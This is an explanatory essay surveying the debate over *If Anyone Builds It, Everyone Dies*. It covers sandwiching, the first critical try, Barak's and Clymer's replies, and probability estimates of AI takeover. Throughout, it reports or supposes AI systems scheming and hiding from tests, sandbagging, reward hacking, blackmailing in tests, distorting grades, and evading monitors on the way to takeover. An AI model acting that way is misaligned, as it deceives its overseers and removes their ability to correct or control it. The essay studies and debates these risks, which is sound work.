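Greenblatt's estimates assume that people can learn to handle dangerous AI by working on AI that is not dangerous yet. If they can't, an extra year of testing would help very little, and the risk under Plan B or C would be almost as high as under Plan E. Researchers had argued about this assumption for years before a book by Yudkowsky and Soares brought the argument to a much larger audience in September 2025.

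### Practising on models that know more than their teachers

In March 2021 Yudkowsky and Evan Hubinger, both then at MIRI, commented on a draft by Ajeya Cotra of Open Philanthropy. She proposed that researchers practise aligning models that already outdo people at some narrow task. GPT-3, for example, had learned a lot about medicine, probably more than many of the people who would rate its answers. Researchers would have to work out how such people could train it to give the best health advice it could, and how they would know they had succeeded.

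Cotra wanted tasks without a clear score, such as summarising, giving advice or writing stories. DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero was unsuitable, even though it plays Go better than any person, because the rules determine who has won and nobody has to judge its moves. In a setup she called "sandwiching", a less capable group of people tries to train the model as well as a more capable group could. For instance, people who cannot program might train a model to write code, and programmers could then check the result.

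Cotra hoped the practice would build know-how and tools, and might lead to a lasting solution to alignment or a way to verify one. She also hoped that researchers would first encounter the worst problems in models too weak to do catastrophic harm. One such problem is the "treacherous turn", in which an AI behaves well until it is strong enough not to.

Yudkowsky's response was much warmer than Cotra had expected. He agreed with her about meeting problems early, though he thought humanity was far down the logistic success curve. He most valued the proposal's puzzle about GPT-3, whose medical knowledge was somewhere in its parameters, although nobody could find it or make the model apply it. He thought that if AI was still this opaque when it became superhuman, everyone would die. He advised Cotra to publicise the puzzle and leave the method open, since he expected most bright ideas in machine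 learning to fail. He also said that MIRI might pay for good work of this kind if Open Philanthropy did not.

Cotra and Yudkowsky disagreed about the lasting solution. Cotra was unsure whether a single, fairly clean method could work at every level of intelligence. Yudkowsky told her it was "not possible. Not for us, anyways." He thought a textbook from the future might contain such a method, but he expected researchers to run out of time while they were still using their equivalent of sigmoids, the functions common in neural networks before researchers adopted simpler ones that worked better.

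A reader objected that insights arrive by luck, so one that takes decades on average still has perhaps a 10–20% chance of arriving within years. For example, if an insight takes 30 years on average and is equally likely to arrive at any moment, the chance of getting it within five years is 1 − e^(−5/30), or about 15%. Another reader replied that a clean method would need several insights. The chance of getting three independent ones within five years is about 0.4%. Cotra's proposal did not depend on finding a clean method, because she thought a less rigorous one might be good enough if models generalised well.

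Yudkowsky also warned her that a method might work in a sandwiching experiment only because of conditions that would not last. The model might have been too weak to understand human psychology in detail, or the experimenters might have optimised its answers only a little. The world might also have stayed much as it was during training, whereas a very capable AI would change it. He wanted researchers to list about five such conditions in their papers, so that nobody would conclude from one success that alignment was solved.

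Tools for reading a model's thoughts have the same weakness. Yudkowsky expected them to produce a few warnings and then stop once an AI could hide its thoughts from them. Hubinger thought that if a model was trying to fool the tools, people had already lost. He hoped to use the tools earlier, to steer training so that no such model would develop. Under his plan, the tools only have to work on weak systems, but researchers have to notice the first signs of deception in time.

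### The book's argument

*If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* had a release date of 16 September 2025, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Book Review*. Collier, in *More Was Possible*, complained that it does not fully explain its premises. The authors give a fuller account of the central one in an online supplement, which a commenter reproduced under *A Non-Review of If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a post by Boaz Barak, who works on AI safety at OpenAI. Put together, the argument runs roughly as follows:

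1. Developers do not choose what an AI wants. Training produces preferences that nobody can predict and that are extremely unlikely to match human ones.
2. AI will become far more capable than people and will gain options it never had in training, such as improving itself or inventing new biotechnology.
3. Before some point, AI cannot kill everyone or resist changes to its goals. After that point it must never try, because it would succeed.
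4. Developers can therefore test their methods only before the gap, but the methods have to work after it, on the first try.
5. An AI after the gap can see that it has a real chance of taking over. An AI before the gap cannot, so the tests leave out the very condition most likely to change its behaviour.
6. Engineers sometimes get an untestable thing right the first time, as with some space probes, but only when they have a strong theory of how it works. Nobody has such a theory of AI.

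The authors conclude that if anyone builds superintelligence with anything like present methods, everyone will die.

The third and fourth steps repeat Yudkowsky's 2022 argument about the first critical try. The fifth adds a reason to expect that try to go differently from earlier tests. Suppose people are considering making a co-worker, Bob, dictator of their country, and first make him mock dictator of a town to see whether he abuses his power. Bob knows that the townspeople are watching and can still deny him the job, so he would have reason to behave well even if he planned to abuse his power later.

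Developers could try to fool an AI into thinking it had a real chance. The supplement says this might work if they understood AI minds well enough to reproduce the state the AI would be in if the chance were real. But they would be relying on a theory of how minds change as they become more intelligent, and they could not test the theory's most important prediction without taking the risk.

The third and fourth steps imply that alignment has to carry over to untested conditions, but they don't show that it will fail. Shlegeris made this point against an earlier version of the argument, remarking that a machine built in America usually works in Australia. Yudkowsky and Soares therefore need their claims about AI motives to show that relying on untested alignment would almost certainly be fatal, and most of their critics attack those claims.

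### A series of small steps, or one large one

Barak replied that in practice there will be many Bobs. Early ones will do short coding tasks, and later ones will do the work of interns, then of senior staff, and eventually something like running a real town. He argued that for the book's story to come true, every one of them would have to seem helpful until the end, hiding its intentions perfectly while still making mistakes at everything else. He thinks people are much more likely to see failures of growing size, and that they can learn a lot from which alignment methods keep working as models get stronger.

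A commenter answered that this is evidence about other problems. Researchers might learn how a method copes with problems such as users tricking a model into breaking its rules, but what the model does once a takeover would succeed may have little to do with those problems. Barak rejected this division because he sees a long series of problems, each slightly harder than the last. For him, the only question is whether the lessons from the first *n* problems carry over to the next one. He also thinks there is no single "Game Day", since models are already in use.

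If someone starts with no idea how often a method works, and it succeeds *n* times out of *n*, Laplace's rule of succession puts the chance that it succeeds the next time at (*n* + 1)/(*n* + 2). After ten generations of well-behaved models, the chance that the eleventh behaves well would be 11/12, or about 92%, which would be very strong evidence against near-certain doom. But the rule assumes that the next case resembles the earlier ones, and Yudkowsky and Soares deny that this holds for the first model that could defeat humanity.

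Even on Barak's assumption, 92% is not very safe, because more models would follow the eleventh. By the same rule, the chance that the next ten generations would all behave well is 11/21, or about 52%. Another commenter similarly argued that a single failure would be final, however many successes came before it.

Greenblatt agreed with Barak that researchers can probably study scheming AIs in advance, but described a case in which this would go badly. In that case, every schemer above capability level X can reliably hide, and AI can take over only at a much higher level, Y. Researchers can catch and study schemers only below X, but their methods have to work up to Y. The schemers they catch may also differ from the ones that hide. Just below X, a method that seems to have stopped a model from scheming may only have made it slightly better at avoiding detection.

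Tests become less informative as schemers get better at passing them. In a made-up example, someone thinks a model is equally likely to be honest or a schemer, and an honest model always passes the test. If a weak schemer passes 30% of the time, a pass lowers the chance that the model is a schemer from 50% to 23%. If a stronger schemer passes 95% of the time, a pass lowers it only to 49%. A company could therefore get a clean result from its most capable model and learn almost nothing about the danger. A hundred clean results would be strong evidence if a schemer had an independent 5% chance of failing each time, but not if it had learned to recognise the test and always passed.

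Another commenter tried to work out how the change could be gradual and still give no warning. In the example, an AI's chance of taking over rises by one percentage point a day, and the AI will act once it believes the chance is 23%, so nothing happens for 22 days. The company might trick the AI into overestimating its chance by five points, so that it acts on day 18, when its true chance is 18%. The company would then have learned something, but at an 18% risk of losing control for good, and the commenter did not know what the company should do next.

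Barak answered that there would be many AI copies from several companies rather than a single being, and that people would discover some attempts early. This helps if the copies differ in how much risk they accept. Copies of one model probably would not differ much, so they might all wait and then act on about the same day.

Barak disagrees with the book only about whether humanity has a single shot. He thinks that if humanity fails, it will have "had many shots and missed them all." He does not think success will come by default, and he does not expect current alignment methods to be good enough for much stronger systems. He can imagine people explaining away one failure after another until a very large catastrophe happens.

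Someone who had worked on a paper about scheming doubted that the failures would even look worse over time. As models get better at recognising tests and companies train against whatever misbehaviour they see, the observed rate of misbehaviour could fall to zero while the cause remained unfixed, and everybody would mistake this for progress.

### Clymer's chain of trustworthy AIs

Joshua Clymer, another AI safety researcher, thinks that takeover is plausible but that the book's arguments fit any probability from 10% to 90%. In *If anyone builds it, everyone will plausibly be fine*, he attributes an estimate of more than 98% to Yudkowsky and describes one way things might go well.

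The first step is to build an AI about as capable as the best people and trustworthy even with unlimited power. Developers train it on narrow tasks under close supervision, then give it wide powers and tell it to prevent a takeover. It now has options it never had in training, such as replacing humanity with puppets that tell it how helpful it is. Clymer thinks its habit of following instructions may well survive the change, because such habits already carry over to situations far from those in training. When researchers trained models to follow instructions using only questions in English, the models also followed instructions in other languages and in programming.

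He also questions the book's use of contraception as an example of a goal that went wrong in new conditions. Most people still want children, and many want them to be biologically their own. If evolution's goal carried over that well, developers' goals might too.

In the second step, the trustworthy AIs solve the rest of the problem. Clymer imagines 10,000 copies of an excellent researcher working at ten times human speed, who could do more in months than the whole field has done so far. They would build a successor only slightly more capable than themselves, and the successor would build the next, so no AI would have to align one vastly cleverer than itself.

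The book had already argued against this sort of plan, much as Yudkowsky had in answering Shah. It said that a merely human-level AI could not solve alignment, and that one smarter than humanity's geniuses would be too dangerous to trust with the job. The commenter Vaniver did not see how Clymer's post responded to this argument, and thought the first step of Clymer's plan assumed a solution to alignment. Another commenter agreed and found it odd that Clymer had left the book's argument to a footnote. Clymer said he regretted writing the post this way.

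But he also has a version that assumes less. The first AI only has to follow instructions on research projects like those it was trained on, perhaps ones that would take a person a year. It need not be safe with unlimited power. It is told to build an AI that people can trust with two-year projects, which then builds one for longer projects, and so on. To judge work that is beyond it, the first AI could divide the task among many copies of itself. It could also test its successor with forecasting questions about past events, without revealing the outcomes.

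Vaniver thought this still depended on somebody being able to tell good work from bad. In an early experiment, a simulated robot hand learned to look as though it was holding a ball, because the people rating it could not see the difference. An AI might likewise learn to give convincing but wrong arguments that an alignment plan is safe. Vaniver also doubted that success in one field is much evidence of success in another. There may be no smooth path from an AI that keeps to accounting rules to one that can run an enormous engineering project without seizing control of the future. Vaniver preferred a comparison to computer security, where people have patched holes for decades and new features keep creating more.

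Vaniver also pointed out that alignment could be lost between one generation of AI and the next. If it has a 98% chance of surviving each step, it has an 82% chance of surviving ten steps and about a 50% chance of surviving 34. Clymer can reply that the AIs put more work into supervision as they become more capable, so the risk need not stay the same. If the risk starts at 2% and halves at every step, alignment has about a 96% chance of surviving the whole chain, however long it is. In effect, the two disagree about whether each generation makes the next one easier or harder to align.

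Researchers also disagree about how to interpret experiments from 2025 that caught OpenAI's models taking covert actions against their instructions. Clymer thought the models did this too rarely to count as full scheming, and that models that scheme only occasionally tend to report one another. One of the researchers behind the experiments agreed that current models do not scheme consistently. But in some tests the models deliberately underperformed even when nobody had given them a goal, and the available countermeasures reduced the misbehaviour without eliminating it.

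Clymer gives good reasons to doubt an estimate of 98%, since no step in his chain is clearly impossible, but he has not shown that the chain is likely to work. Developers would have to start it with an AI capable of a year's research, and a commenter who also found 98% too high thought that danger begins at about that level. An AI that can plan a year of original work can also reason about why it is doing the work and what it could do instead.

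### How long human-level AI would last

Clymer's chain takes time, as does almost every other way of using AI to make AI safe. MIRI's *The Problem*, a 2025 essay written mainly by Rob Bensinger, suggests there will be little time. It puts the chance of extinction above 90% unless governments step in soon and aggressively. It also claims that once AI can do a task at all, it almost immediately becomes vastly better than people at it. In Go, AI went within a year from never beating the weakest professionals to never losing to the strongest.

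Greenblatt objected to the general claim. A defender of the essay admitted that the claim was exaggerated and gave some dates. Go programs played passably by about 2009 and took eight more years to far surpass every human. In chess, the same progress took about forty years. AI had been writing essays and code since about 2020 and was still roughly comparable with people in 2025.

The defender thought the essay was right in another sense. If a job allows an error rate of at most 10%, a system that makes more errors is useless for it. The first system to meet the standard is also faster and cheaper than a person and never gets tired, so employers switch almost at once. This explains why AI can replace people suddenly, but it does not show that AI will quickly go from human ability to far beyond it.

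Shlegeris considered the speed of progress the worst thing to exaggerate, because it is where other safety researchers disagree with MIRI most. If roughly human-level AI exists for several years before superintelligence, the world will have changed a great deal in the meantime. The weaker AI might have alarmed governments, and researchers could have used it for alignment work, studied how it goes wrong, and had it guard more dangerous systems. One critic thought that three such years would make a takeover about a third as likely. If a takeover would otherwise be nearly certain, that still leaves a risk of about one in three.

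A defender of MIRI's view said that all the hopeful stories looked far-fetched and would probably fail together, so adding up their chances overstates the total. Another critic replied with estimates for a good outcome. The critic gave about a 60% chance that AI won't start scheming until some time after it surpasses the top experts at nearly everything, and about a 35% chance that this happens and people also manage to hand alignment research over to such AI. These estimates imply a nearly 60% chance of the handover if scheming does start that late.

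Yudkowsky denied that slow progress removes the gap between weaker and more powerful AI. He compared AI to a dragon growing up in a city. Whether it takes a day or a decade, the dragon at some point becomes able to burn the city down, and all its owners' experience comes from before that point. He argued that having a hundred dragons with different owners does not change this.

He then described how even a careful society might fail. In his example, two dozen things change between the period when people can survive failures and the period when they can't. People notice twelve of these changes early and think of six more in time to test them, but they don't foresee the other six. Two-thirds of their safety methods still work after the unforeseen changes, but a third fail and everyone dies.

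A reader asked why two-thirds would not be enough. The answer depends on whether every method has to work or only one does, as with Karnofsky's plan and playbook. With six independent methods that each have a two-thirds chance of working, the chance of survival is about 9% if all of them have to work and over 99.8% if one is enough. A set of monitors that can each shut the AI down is more like a playbook, as long as they fail independently. But an AI looking for a way past all of them would make their failures much less independent.

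Shlegeris doubted that so many things would change together. In his view, AI has to reach two levels to be dangerous, one at which it starts wanting to take over and another at which it can, and he saw no strong reason for them to be close together. If AI wants power long before it can seize it, researchers can study that desire while it is harmless and test ways to remove it. If AI can seize power long before it wants to, researchers can get help from very capable AI that doesn't want power. Disaster is most likely if AI reaches both levels at nearly the same time, which is more likely when progress is fast.

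One participant accepted much of this reasoning but thought AI was still unlike any other technology. If a satellite had largely different programs for tests and for flight, and its engineers could run only the test program before launch, they could fix every fault they found and still not know what would happen in orbit. Similarly, an AI that recognises a genuine opportunity may behave in ways that testing did not reveal. Slow progress gives developers more time to test, but it does not let them observe that behaviour in advance.

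Some people expect far less warning than even MIRI does. *Foom & Doom 1* predicts that a new kind of AI will replace today's language models and will need only 0–30 person-years of research to go from seeming irrelevant to superintelligence. A hundred researchers could do 30 person-years in under four months. It notes that *AI 2027*, a widely read scenario, assumes millions of person-years for the same progress. The new kind of AI could arrive soon, and most of what researchers had learned about language models might not apply to it. This challenges Barak's argument that if a new kind of AI is necessary, people should at least expect it later and worry less about the current kind.

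Yudkowsky doubted that companies would use the extra years well even if people got them. He added that if a couple of years of testing were enough, governments could secure them by much less drastic means than a worldwide shutdown. Someone who is optimistic about the science but not about the companies should therefore also want a delay, though a shorter one.

### The demand for evidence of alien motives

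In *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) dispute the book's claim that training gives AI strange preferences. They run Mechanize, an AI company, and write that critics accuse it of helping to destroy the world. They complain that the chapter making the book's main case for misalignment contains a dialogue between aliens and a story about an invented company, but almost no research on real models.

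The online supplement does list real cases. Models have resorted to blackmail in tests and cheated on coding tasks, a chatbot has called itself "MechaHitler", and others have flattered users or encouraged their delusions. Barnett and colleagues answer that these failings are all human and rare, so they are better evidence that AIs have human-like motives than alien ones. A commenter thought this missed the danger, because one person with superhuman intelligence and ordinary selfish wishes could also be a disaster for everybody else.

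They have a stronger reply to the book's comparison with evolution. Natural selection acts only on genes, which don't record what an animal learns during its life. Training adjusts every connection in a neural network directly, so it is more like how a brain learns. A child brought up where everyone condemns lending money at interest will almost certainly come to condemn it too, and in this sense people do get what they train for. This makes it much less likely that an AI's preferences will be unrelated to its training. The argument is less reassuring about power, because many people who were brought up not to steal do so when they are sure nobody will catch them.

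Critics call the book's theory unfalsifiable because of how it treats good behaviour by AI. Millions of people use AI every day, often in situations that its training didn't cover, and rarely if ever catch it plotting. Yudkowsky and Soares say this shows little, because developers trained the AI to sound friendly. The Mechanize founders reply that one could dismiss a colleague's kindness in the same way, since the home-made cookies he brings in might be poisoned. But people have vast experience with colleagues, who also share their biology and upbringing, and very little with minds that developers made by training.

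Researchers can reasonably treat blackmail as stronger evidence of danger than politeness is of safety, since a dangerous AI might well be polite but a safe one would hardly ever resort to blackmail. Politeness still deserves some weight, because if seeing a model attempt blackmail raises the estimated risk, then looking for blackmail and not finding it has to lower the estimate, at least slightly. A logical argument can support a warning about systems that don't exist yet, as commenters who defended the book said, but on such a messy subject it rarely justifies near-certainty without supporting observations.

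Barnett and colleagues point out that power comes in degrees. Microsoft can resist a good deal of outside control, but it cannot conquer the world. They expect AI to pass through a similar stage, during which people can watch it and correct their mistakes, much as OpenAI made its models more controllable from GPT-1 to GPT-5 by fixing problems after release. The comparison works because Microsoft's conduct is fairly visible, so it would help much less with an AI that behaved well throughout that stage because it was waiting for a better opportunity.

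Changing Lanes' *Book Review* argued that Yudkowsky and Soares never establish that a capable AI must come to want things, but a note later added to the reposted review describes an Anthropic experiment that "suggests this might be starting to happen". Models had to grade transcripts and learned how their grades would affect each transcript's author. They gave positive grades about 74% of the time when a negative grade would lead to the author's punishment, but only 3% of the time when a positive grade would. The models apparently cared enough about the consequences to distort their grades, though if this was a motive, it looks like mercy, which is a very human one.

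The dispute over whether there is only one chance to get alignment right has also continued. *Irretrievability, or Murphy's Curse of Oneshotness upon ASI* opposes the kind of view Christiano stated in 2022, that people can learn a lot about alignment before the first critical try. A commenter on the essay pointed out this disagreement by quoting him.

### Observations that could settle it

Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the people behind *AI 2027*, told Barak that he expects progress to be fairly continuous but very fast. He therefore does not expect an AI to scheme against its developer, seize the data centre or win the managers' trust, cause more trouble, and only then be caught. If this happened several times before any AI could take over the world, he would change his mind and agree that people had had several chances to learn how to control AI of that strength. Such incidents could happen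 before the gap, though each would be uncomfortably close to it.

Shlegeris suggested a safer test using reward hacking, where a model earns a high score by cheating. Researchers could deliberately make the scoring worse to imitate supervisors who can no longer keep up. If they found methods that prevented reward hacking and kept working as models slowly grew, he would expect those methods to survive another tenfold increase in effective computing power. If instead every tenfold increase brought bizarre behaviour that nobody could have found in weaker models, even knowing what to look for, he would start to expect more of it. He did not think researchers had seen many cases like that. Yudkowsky replied that only what people did find earlier matters, not what they could have found.

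This objection suggests a fairer test, in which researchers have to predict what the next model will do. Repeated correct predictions would favour Barak's view, while repeated surprises would favour Yudkowsky's, especially if a model that had passed every test misbehaved as soon as it had a real but limited opportunity. Researchers could see either result in time, provided that they detected any misbehaviour and the opportunity was small enough for everyone to survive.

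Low failure rates would be harder to interpret. One commenter wanted companies to get misbehaviour in current models close to zero before building stronger ones, since they were asking the public to believe they could manage much harder cases later. Another worried that researchers with this target would mistake a falling rate for progress. The rate would be more informative if researchers used kinds of tests that nobody had used in training.

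Nobody can observe before the gap whether an AI holds back when it correctly believes that a takeover would succeed, because the first AI in that position would itself be the experiment. The closest substitute is a theory good enough to predict how a mind will behave once it has the opportunity, a possibility accepted in principle in the book's supplement. Developers could test part of such a theory in advance by predicting how each new model will act in situations its predecessors never faced. Nobody in these exchanges claimed to have a theory with a record of passing such tests.

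## A five-stage calculation of low risk, and the objection to it

There is no tested theory of how AI motives develop, so anyone estimating the risk has to combine guesses about smaller questions. The philosophy blogger Bentham's Bulldog does this openly in *Against If Anyone Builds It Everyone Dies*, his review of Yudkowsky and Soares's book. He splits the path to disaster into five stages, guesses humanity's chance of escaping at each, and concludes that misaligned AI has a 2.6% chance of killing or disempowering everyone.

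He calls himself a "rosy optimist" but doesn't find the figure reassuring. He compares it to the risk of riding in a car driven by a ten-year-old, and he urges readers to try to get jobs in alignment. He objects that the book's prediction of near-certain doom makes everything except a ban look futile, whereas he thinks alignment research is hugely important.

### The five stages

Each of his probabilities assumes that humanity has not already escaped at an earlier stage.

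| Stage | How humanity escapes | Chance of escaping here | Risk left afterwards | Does the stage credit incremental work? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Nobody ever builds superintelligent agents | 10% | 90% | No |
| 2 | Ordinary training makes AI aligned well enough | 70% | 27% | Yes, work that companies do anyway |
| 3 | Researchers find better alignment methods in time | 70% | 8.1% | Yes |
| 4 | AI causes a frightening near miss and people shut it down | 60% | 3.2% | Partly, since tests could reveal the danger |
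| 5 | Superintelligence turns out to be unable to defeat humanity | 20% | 2.6% | No |

The final risk is 0.9 × 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.4 × 0.8, or about 0.026. The last column, which shows whether incremental work could help at each stage, is fairly easy to fill in from the reasons Bentham's Bulldog gives, though he does not sort the stages this way.

He thinks superintelligent agents will very probably arrive, because AI is progressing fast, trillions of dollars are going into it, and companies are already building systems that carry out plans. But agents might never work well, the product might stop paying for itself, or governments might agree on a ban. Max Harms, an alignment researcher at MIRI, asked him what period the 10% covered, and he said any time up to the very distant future.

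He disagrees most with Yudkowsky and Soares about whether ordinary training will work. He thinks they put the chance at about 0%. He compares reinforcement learning to feeding a rat when it does one thing and shocking it when it does another, and he expects an AI trained enough, in enough settings, to keep doing what people want. He wrote that nobody had seen models seriously consider a takeover in their written reasoning, and that models were not yet clever enough to hide such thoughts. He also doubts that training gives an AI an unlimited goal, since most people's aims do not require conquering the Earth.

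One reader thought success at this stage might only mean that ordinary training produces AI that is kind enough to leave people alive but keeps nearly all the future's resources for itself. Bentham's Bulldog counts permanent disempowerment as doom, so his 70% has to be the chance of avoiding this outcome too.

If ordinary training fails, he expects researchers to have other options. Besides interpretability and staged tests, they could train some models to lie as skilfully as possible, then learn to recognise the patterns that go with lying. He also expects to have years in which AI can help with the research, partly because he thinks systems that plan and act lag behind those that answer questions. Harms answers that chatbots are becoming more like agents every day.

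The near misses at stage four would come from weaker AI with similar aims, which might attempt a coup and fail, or kill a lot of people. Bentham's Bulldog expects these to cause a reaction like the one against nuclear power after Chernobyl. He lists the chance of a shutdown as 60% but elsewhere puts it at about 50%. Using the lower figure would raise the final risk from 2.6% to 3.2%.

The last 20% is for the possibility that intelligence is not enough. Developing a technology that could kill everyone might require experiments too conspicuous to hide, or no such technology might exist. John von Neumann, perhaps the cleverest person who ever lived, could not have taken over the world. Bentham's Bulldog lowered this figure from 30% after learning that advanced AI could plausibly run on a personal computer rather than in a data centre.

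### How much alignment work contributes

Ordinary training and better methods together cut the risk to about one-eleventh of what it would otherwise be. Without either, the remaining figures give a risk of 0.9 × 0.4 × 0.8, or about 29%. With ordinary training alone, they give 8.6%. So Bentham's Bulldog thinks humanity would very probably survive even if nobody improved on the methods companies use anyway. That makes him much more hopeful about a minimal-dignity future than Karnofsky's "more than 10%" requires.

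This puts him near the top of the logistic success curve, where the curve is flat again. At a 97.4% chance of survival, a small gain in log odds adds about a tenth as many percentage points as it would at 50%. His case for doing more work therefore rests on how much is at stake, as Shulman's comparison with tracking asteroids does.

The 2.6% he is known for covers only misaligned AI. He gives about an 8% chance that people use AI to cause extinction or permanent disempowerment in other ways. If the two risks do not overlap, his total is nearly 11%.

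### The multiple-stage fallacy

Harms replied in *Bentham's Bulldog is wrong about AI risk* that this is an example of the multiple-stage fallacy, a term Yudkowsky coined about ten years earlier. Anybody can make an event look unlikely by splitting it into enough steps. If each of five stages has a 90% chance of going wrong, the chance that all five do is only 59%, and at 80% each it is about 33%. Bentham's Bulldog gives both results himself as reasons to doubt that doom is nearly certain.

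The multiplication is correct, so any mistake must be in the estimates. Yudkowsky, as quoted by Harms, argues that people don't revise their later estimates enough after imagining that the earlier steps happened. They also forget other routes to the same result and avoid extreme probabilities.

Bentham's Bulldog agrees that people make the mistake of not revising their estimates for later stages after the earlier ones are passed. His example is the forecaster Nate Silver, who listed a series of stages Donald Trump would have to get through. A candidate who gets through three stages that were expected to stop him is stronger than people thought, and will probably get through the rest.

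AI could be similar. Suppose ordinary training has a 95% chance of working if alignment is easy and a 20% chance if it is hard. If there is a two-thirds chance that alignment is easy, training has a 70% chance of working overall, as at stage two. But if training fails, the chance that alignment is hard rises from 33% to 89%. If better methods have the same odds as training in each case, their overall chance of working is now 28% instead of 70%. The final risk becomes 6.2%.

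Bentham's Bulldog had already answered this charge in a footnote to his review. He said that he was explicitly conditioning each figure on the failure of the earlier escapes, and that people also make the opposite mistake of not multiplying when they should. Harms thinks that saying so is not enough, because the reasons given for stage three include two methods that have already failed by that stage. These are directing an AI's drives through reinforcement learning and training it in many environments so that its friendliness carries over.

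Harms suggests merging the two alignment stages into one with a 91% chance of success. The result is the same, but counting the same evidence twice becomes harder, and readers are more likely to doubt a single 91% estimate than two modest-looking estimates of 70%. His objection does not establish the right figure. Lie detectors and the study of internal states go beyond ordinary training, so they could still work after ordinary training had failed. Harms replies that catching an AI plotting does not tell anyone how to fix it. Yudkowsky made a similar argument in "Death with Dignity".

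Harms and Bentham's Bulldog each conceded a point about ordinary training. Bentham's Bulldog had written that existing models are nice and friendly. After Harms mentioned several that had behaved badly, including one that had learned to flatter its users through training on human approval, Bentham's Bulldog said privately that the models were better described as lacking agency than as nice. Harms had argued that training on human ratings teaches an AI to say what the raters want to hear, so an AI trained on slaveholders' ratings would defend slavery. A commenter pointed out that Bentham's Bulldog had used the method's name loosely to mean ordinary alignment techniques in general. Harms checked with Bentham's Bulldog and agreed that the criticism had been too narrow.

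A commenter on *Against If Anyone Builds It Everyone Dies* raised a different problem, that errors in the five estimates are probably correlated. Conditional probabilities account for connections between events, but they don't correct for bias in the person making the estimates. Someone who is too hopeful about AI in general will probably be too hopeful at every stage.

Even a small doubt of this kind can raise the estimate considerably. Suppose a reader gives 90% weight to Bentham's Bulldog's figures and 10% to a view on which every stage has a 90% chance of going wrong. The reader's estimate of the risk is then 0.9 × 2.6% + 0.1 × 59%, or about 8%. Bentham's Bulldog makes the same point with smaller numbers, and says he does not find an estimate near 30% totally insane.

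### Missing routes and middling guesses

The five stages describe a disaster in which misaligned AI defeats humanity because nobody stops it in time. Harms lists other possible disasters. One power-hungry AI might hold everyone hostage with a biological weapon, even if nearly all other AIs were aligned. People might also gradually give up control to stay competitive. Some of the escapes do not help against these disasters. For example, even if no technology can kill everyone, AI might still outcompete people economically or persuade them to hand over power.

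Bentham's Bulldog suggests that someone who finds the whole subject too hard could say 50% at each of the five stages and arrive at a risk of 1 in 32, or about 3%. But guessing 50% at each stage gives 6% with four stages and 0.1% with ten, so the answer depends mainly on how many stages there are. Harms shows how easily the same method can produce a high estimate of risk. To survive superintelligence for a hundred years, humanity has to survive each year, and 99% sounds like a reasonable guess for the chance of surviving a year such as 2093. Multiplying a hundred such guesses gives a 63% chance that superintelligence kills everyone at some point in the century.

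Reluctance to give probabilities near 100% also makes the final estimate too low, though less noticeably. If each of twenty steps really has a 97% chance of happening, the chance that all of them happen is 54%. A cautious person who never goes above 90% for any step would get at most 12%.

### Near misses and the claim about building it

Harms is most scornful about the near miss, and he uses his opponent's arithmetic to argue against it. The AI has to do something frightening, and people have to notice, unite against it, win, and ban the technology more or less permanently. If each of these has an 80% chance, the chance of all five is about 33%. Replacing the 60% with 33% raises the final risk to 4.4%.

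He also doubts the comparison with Chernobyl, since countries kept running nuclear plants and are still building them. After an AI disaster, he expects governments to shut down civilian research and race one another with their own projects. Bentham's Bulldog told him that the smallest sufficient warning might be the first murder by an AI, or a long-running criminal enterprise. It seems very uncertain whether such an event would lead to a worldwide ban, and 60% is a high probability to assign to it.

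Harms also thinks a ban should not count against the book at all, because Yudkowsky and Soares describe what happens if anyone builds superintelligence, and they hope nobody will. Harms would use only two stages: people might not build it, perhaps because of a warning, and if they do, things might still be fine.

If people build superintelligence and never halt its development, Bentham's Bulldog's remaining figures give a risk of 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.8, or 7.2%. Harms guesses that Yudkowsky would say about 99% for a strong superintelligence built without an alignment breakthrough, though Yudkowsky himself avoids giving a number. The gap is still enormous, but it now concerns one question. Harms thinks anyone who puts the risk below 5%, given that someone builds superintelligence, is overconfident or uninformed. On this reading, Bentham's Bulldog's estimate is just above that threshold.

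### Four ways to survive

An earlier model of this kind is Joe Carlsmith's 2021 report, "Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?", which sets out six premises that together lead to catastrophe. A reader who gave each premise 80% would get a risk of 26%, and could lower it by doubting any one of them. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne, in *AI Survival Stories*, object that stories of destruction tempt people to call them speculative and stop there. They want sceptics to explain how humanity will survive, and they name four main ways:

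- *T*, a technical plateau: scientific barriers keep AI from becoming extremely powerful.
- *C*, a cultural plateau: humanity bans the research.
- *A*, alignment: AI becomes extremely powerful, but its goals keep it from destroying humanity.
- *O*, oversight: people reliably detect and disable any AI that has the goal of destroying humanity.

AI destroys humanity only if all four fail, so the probability of doom is

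P(not *T*) × P(not *C*, given not *T*) × P(not *A*, given neither *T* nor *C*) × P(not *O*, given none of *T*, *C* or *A*).

They do this calculation for several imaginary people. Each of the four stories has a percentage, which is its chance of success if the earlier ones have failed.

| Imaginary person | *T* | *C* | *A* | *O* | Chance of doom |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong optimist | 90% | 90% | 90% | 90% | 0.01% |
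| Moderate optimist | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% | 6.25% |
| Alignment fan | 10% | 20% | 50% | 40% | 21.6% |
| Cultural plateau fan | 5% | 30% | 20% | 10% | 47.9% |
| Pessimist | 10% | 10% | 10% | 10% | 65.6% |

They also describe a hesitant pessimist who gives each story a 5% to 25% chance, and they put this person's estimate of the chance of doom between roughly 24% and 81%. The lower figure should be 32%, because there are four stories and 0.75 to the fourth power is 0.316. With five stories, it would be 24%.

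Without picking one of these profiles, Cappelen and colleagues argue that each story faces serious difficulties, so strong optimism is inappropriate and the risk is significant, "say at least 5%". Someone who gives the two plateaus together an 80% chance must still give alignment or oversight a 75% chance of working in the remaining cases to keep the risk down to 5%.

They multiply probabilities just as Bentham's Bulldog does, but the multiple-stage fallacy threatens their conclusion less. A product like this comes out too low if later estimates aren't revised to assume that earlier escapes have failed, or if the estimator avoids high probabilities of failure. A true risk above the calculated one would undermine Bentham's Bulldog's "only 2.6%" but not their "at least 5%". Their figure could still be too high if they have overlooked ways to survive, and they say that a fuller model could include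 some.

Their 5% is also not comparable with most estimates of AI takeover. They look ahead a few thousand years, and they count humanity as surviving if AI runs the world but leaves people a good deal of freedom in their own lives, which Greenblatt and Karnofsky would call a takeover.

### What incremental work can bring about

A technical plateau could happen without anyone working toward it. Incremental work most directly affects alignment and oversight. For oversight, Cappelen and colleagues recommend investing in ways to detect and disable misaligned AI, such as lie detectors and a shutdown button. For alignment, they recommend better technical tools. They also recommend treating AI systems well, because a system has more reason to fight people who try to dominate it.

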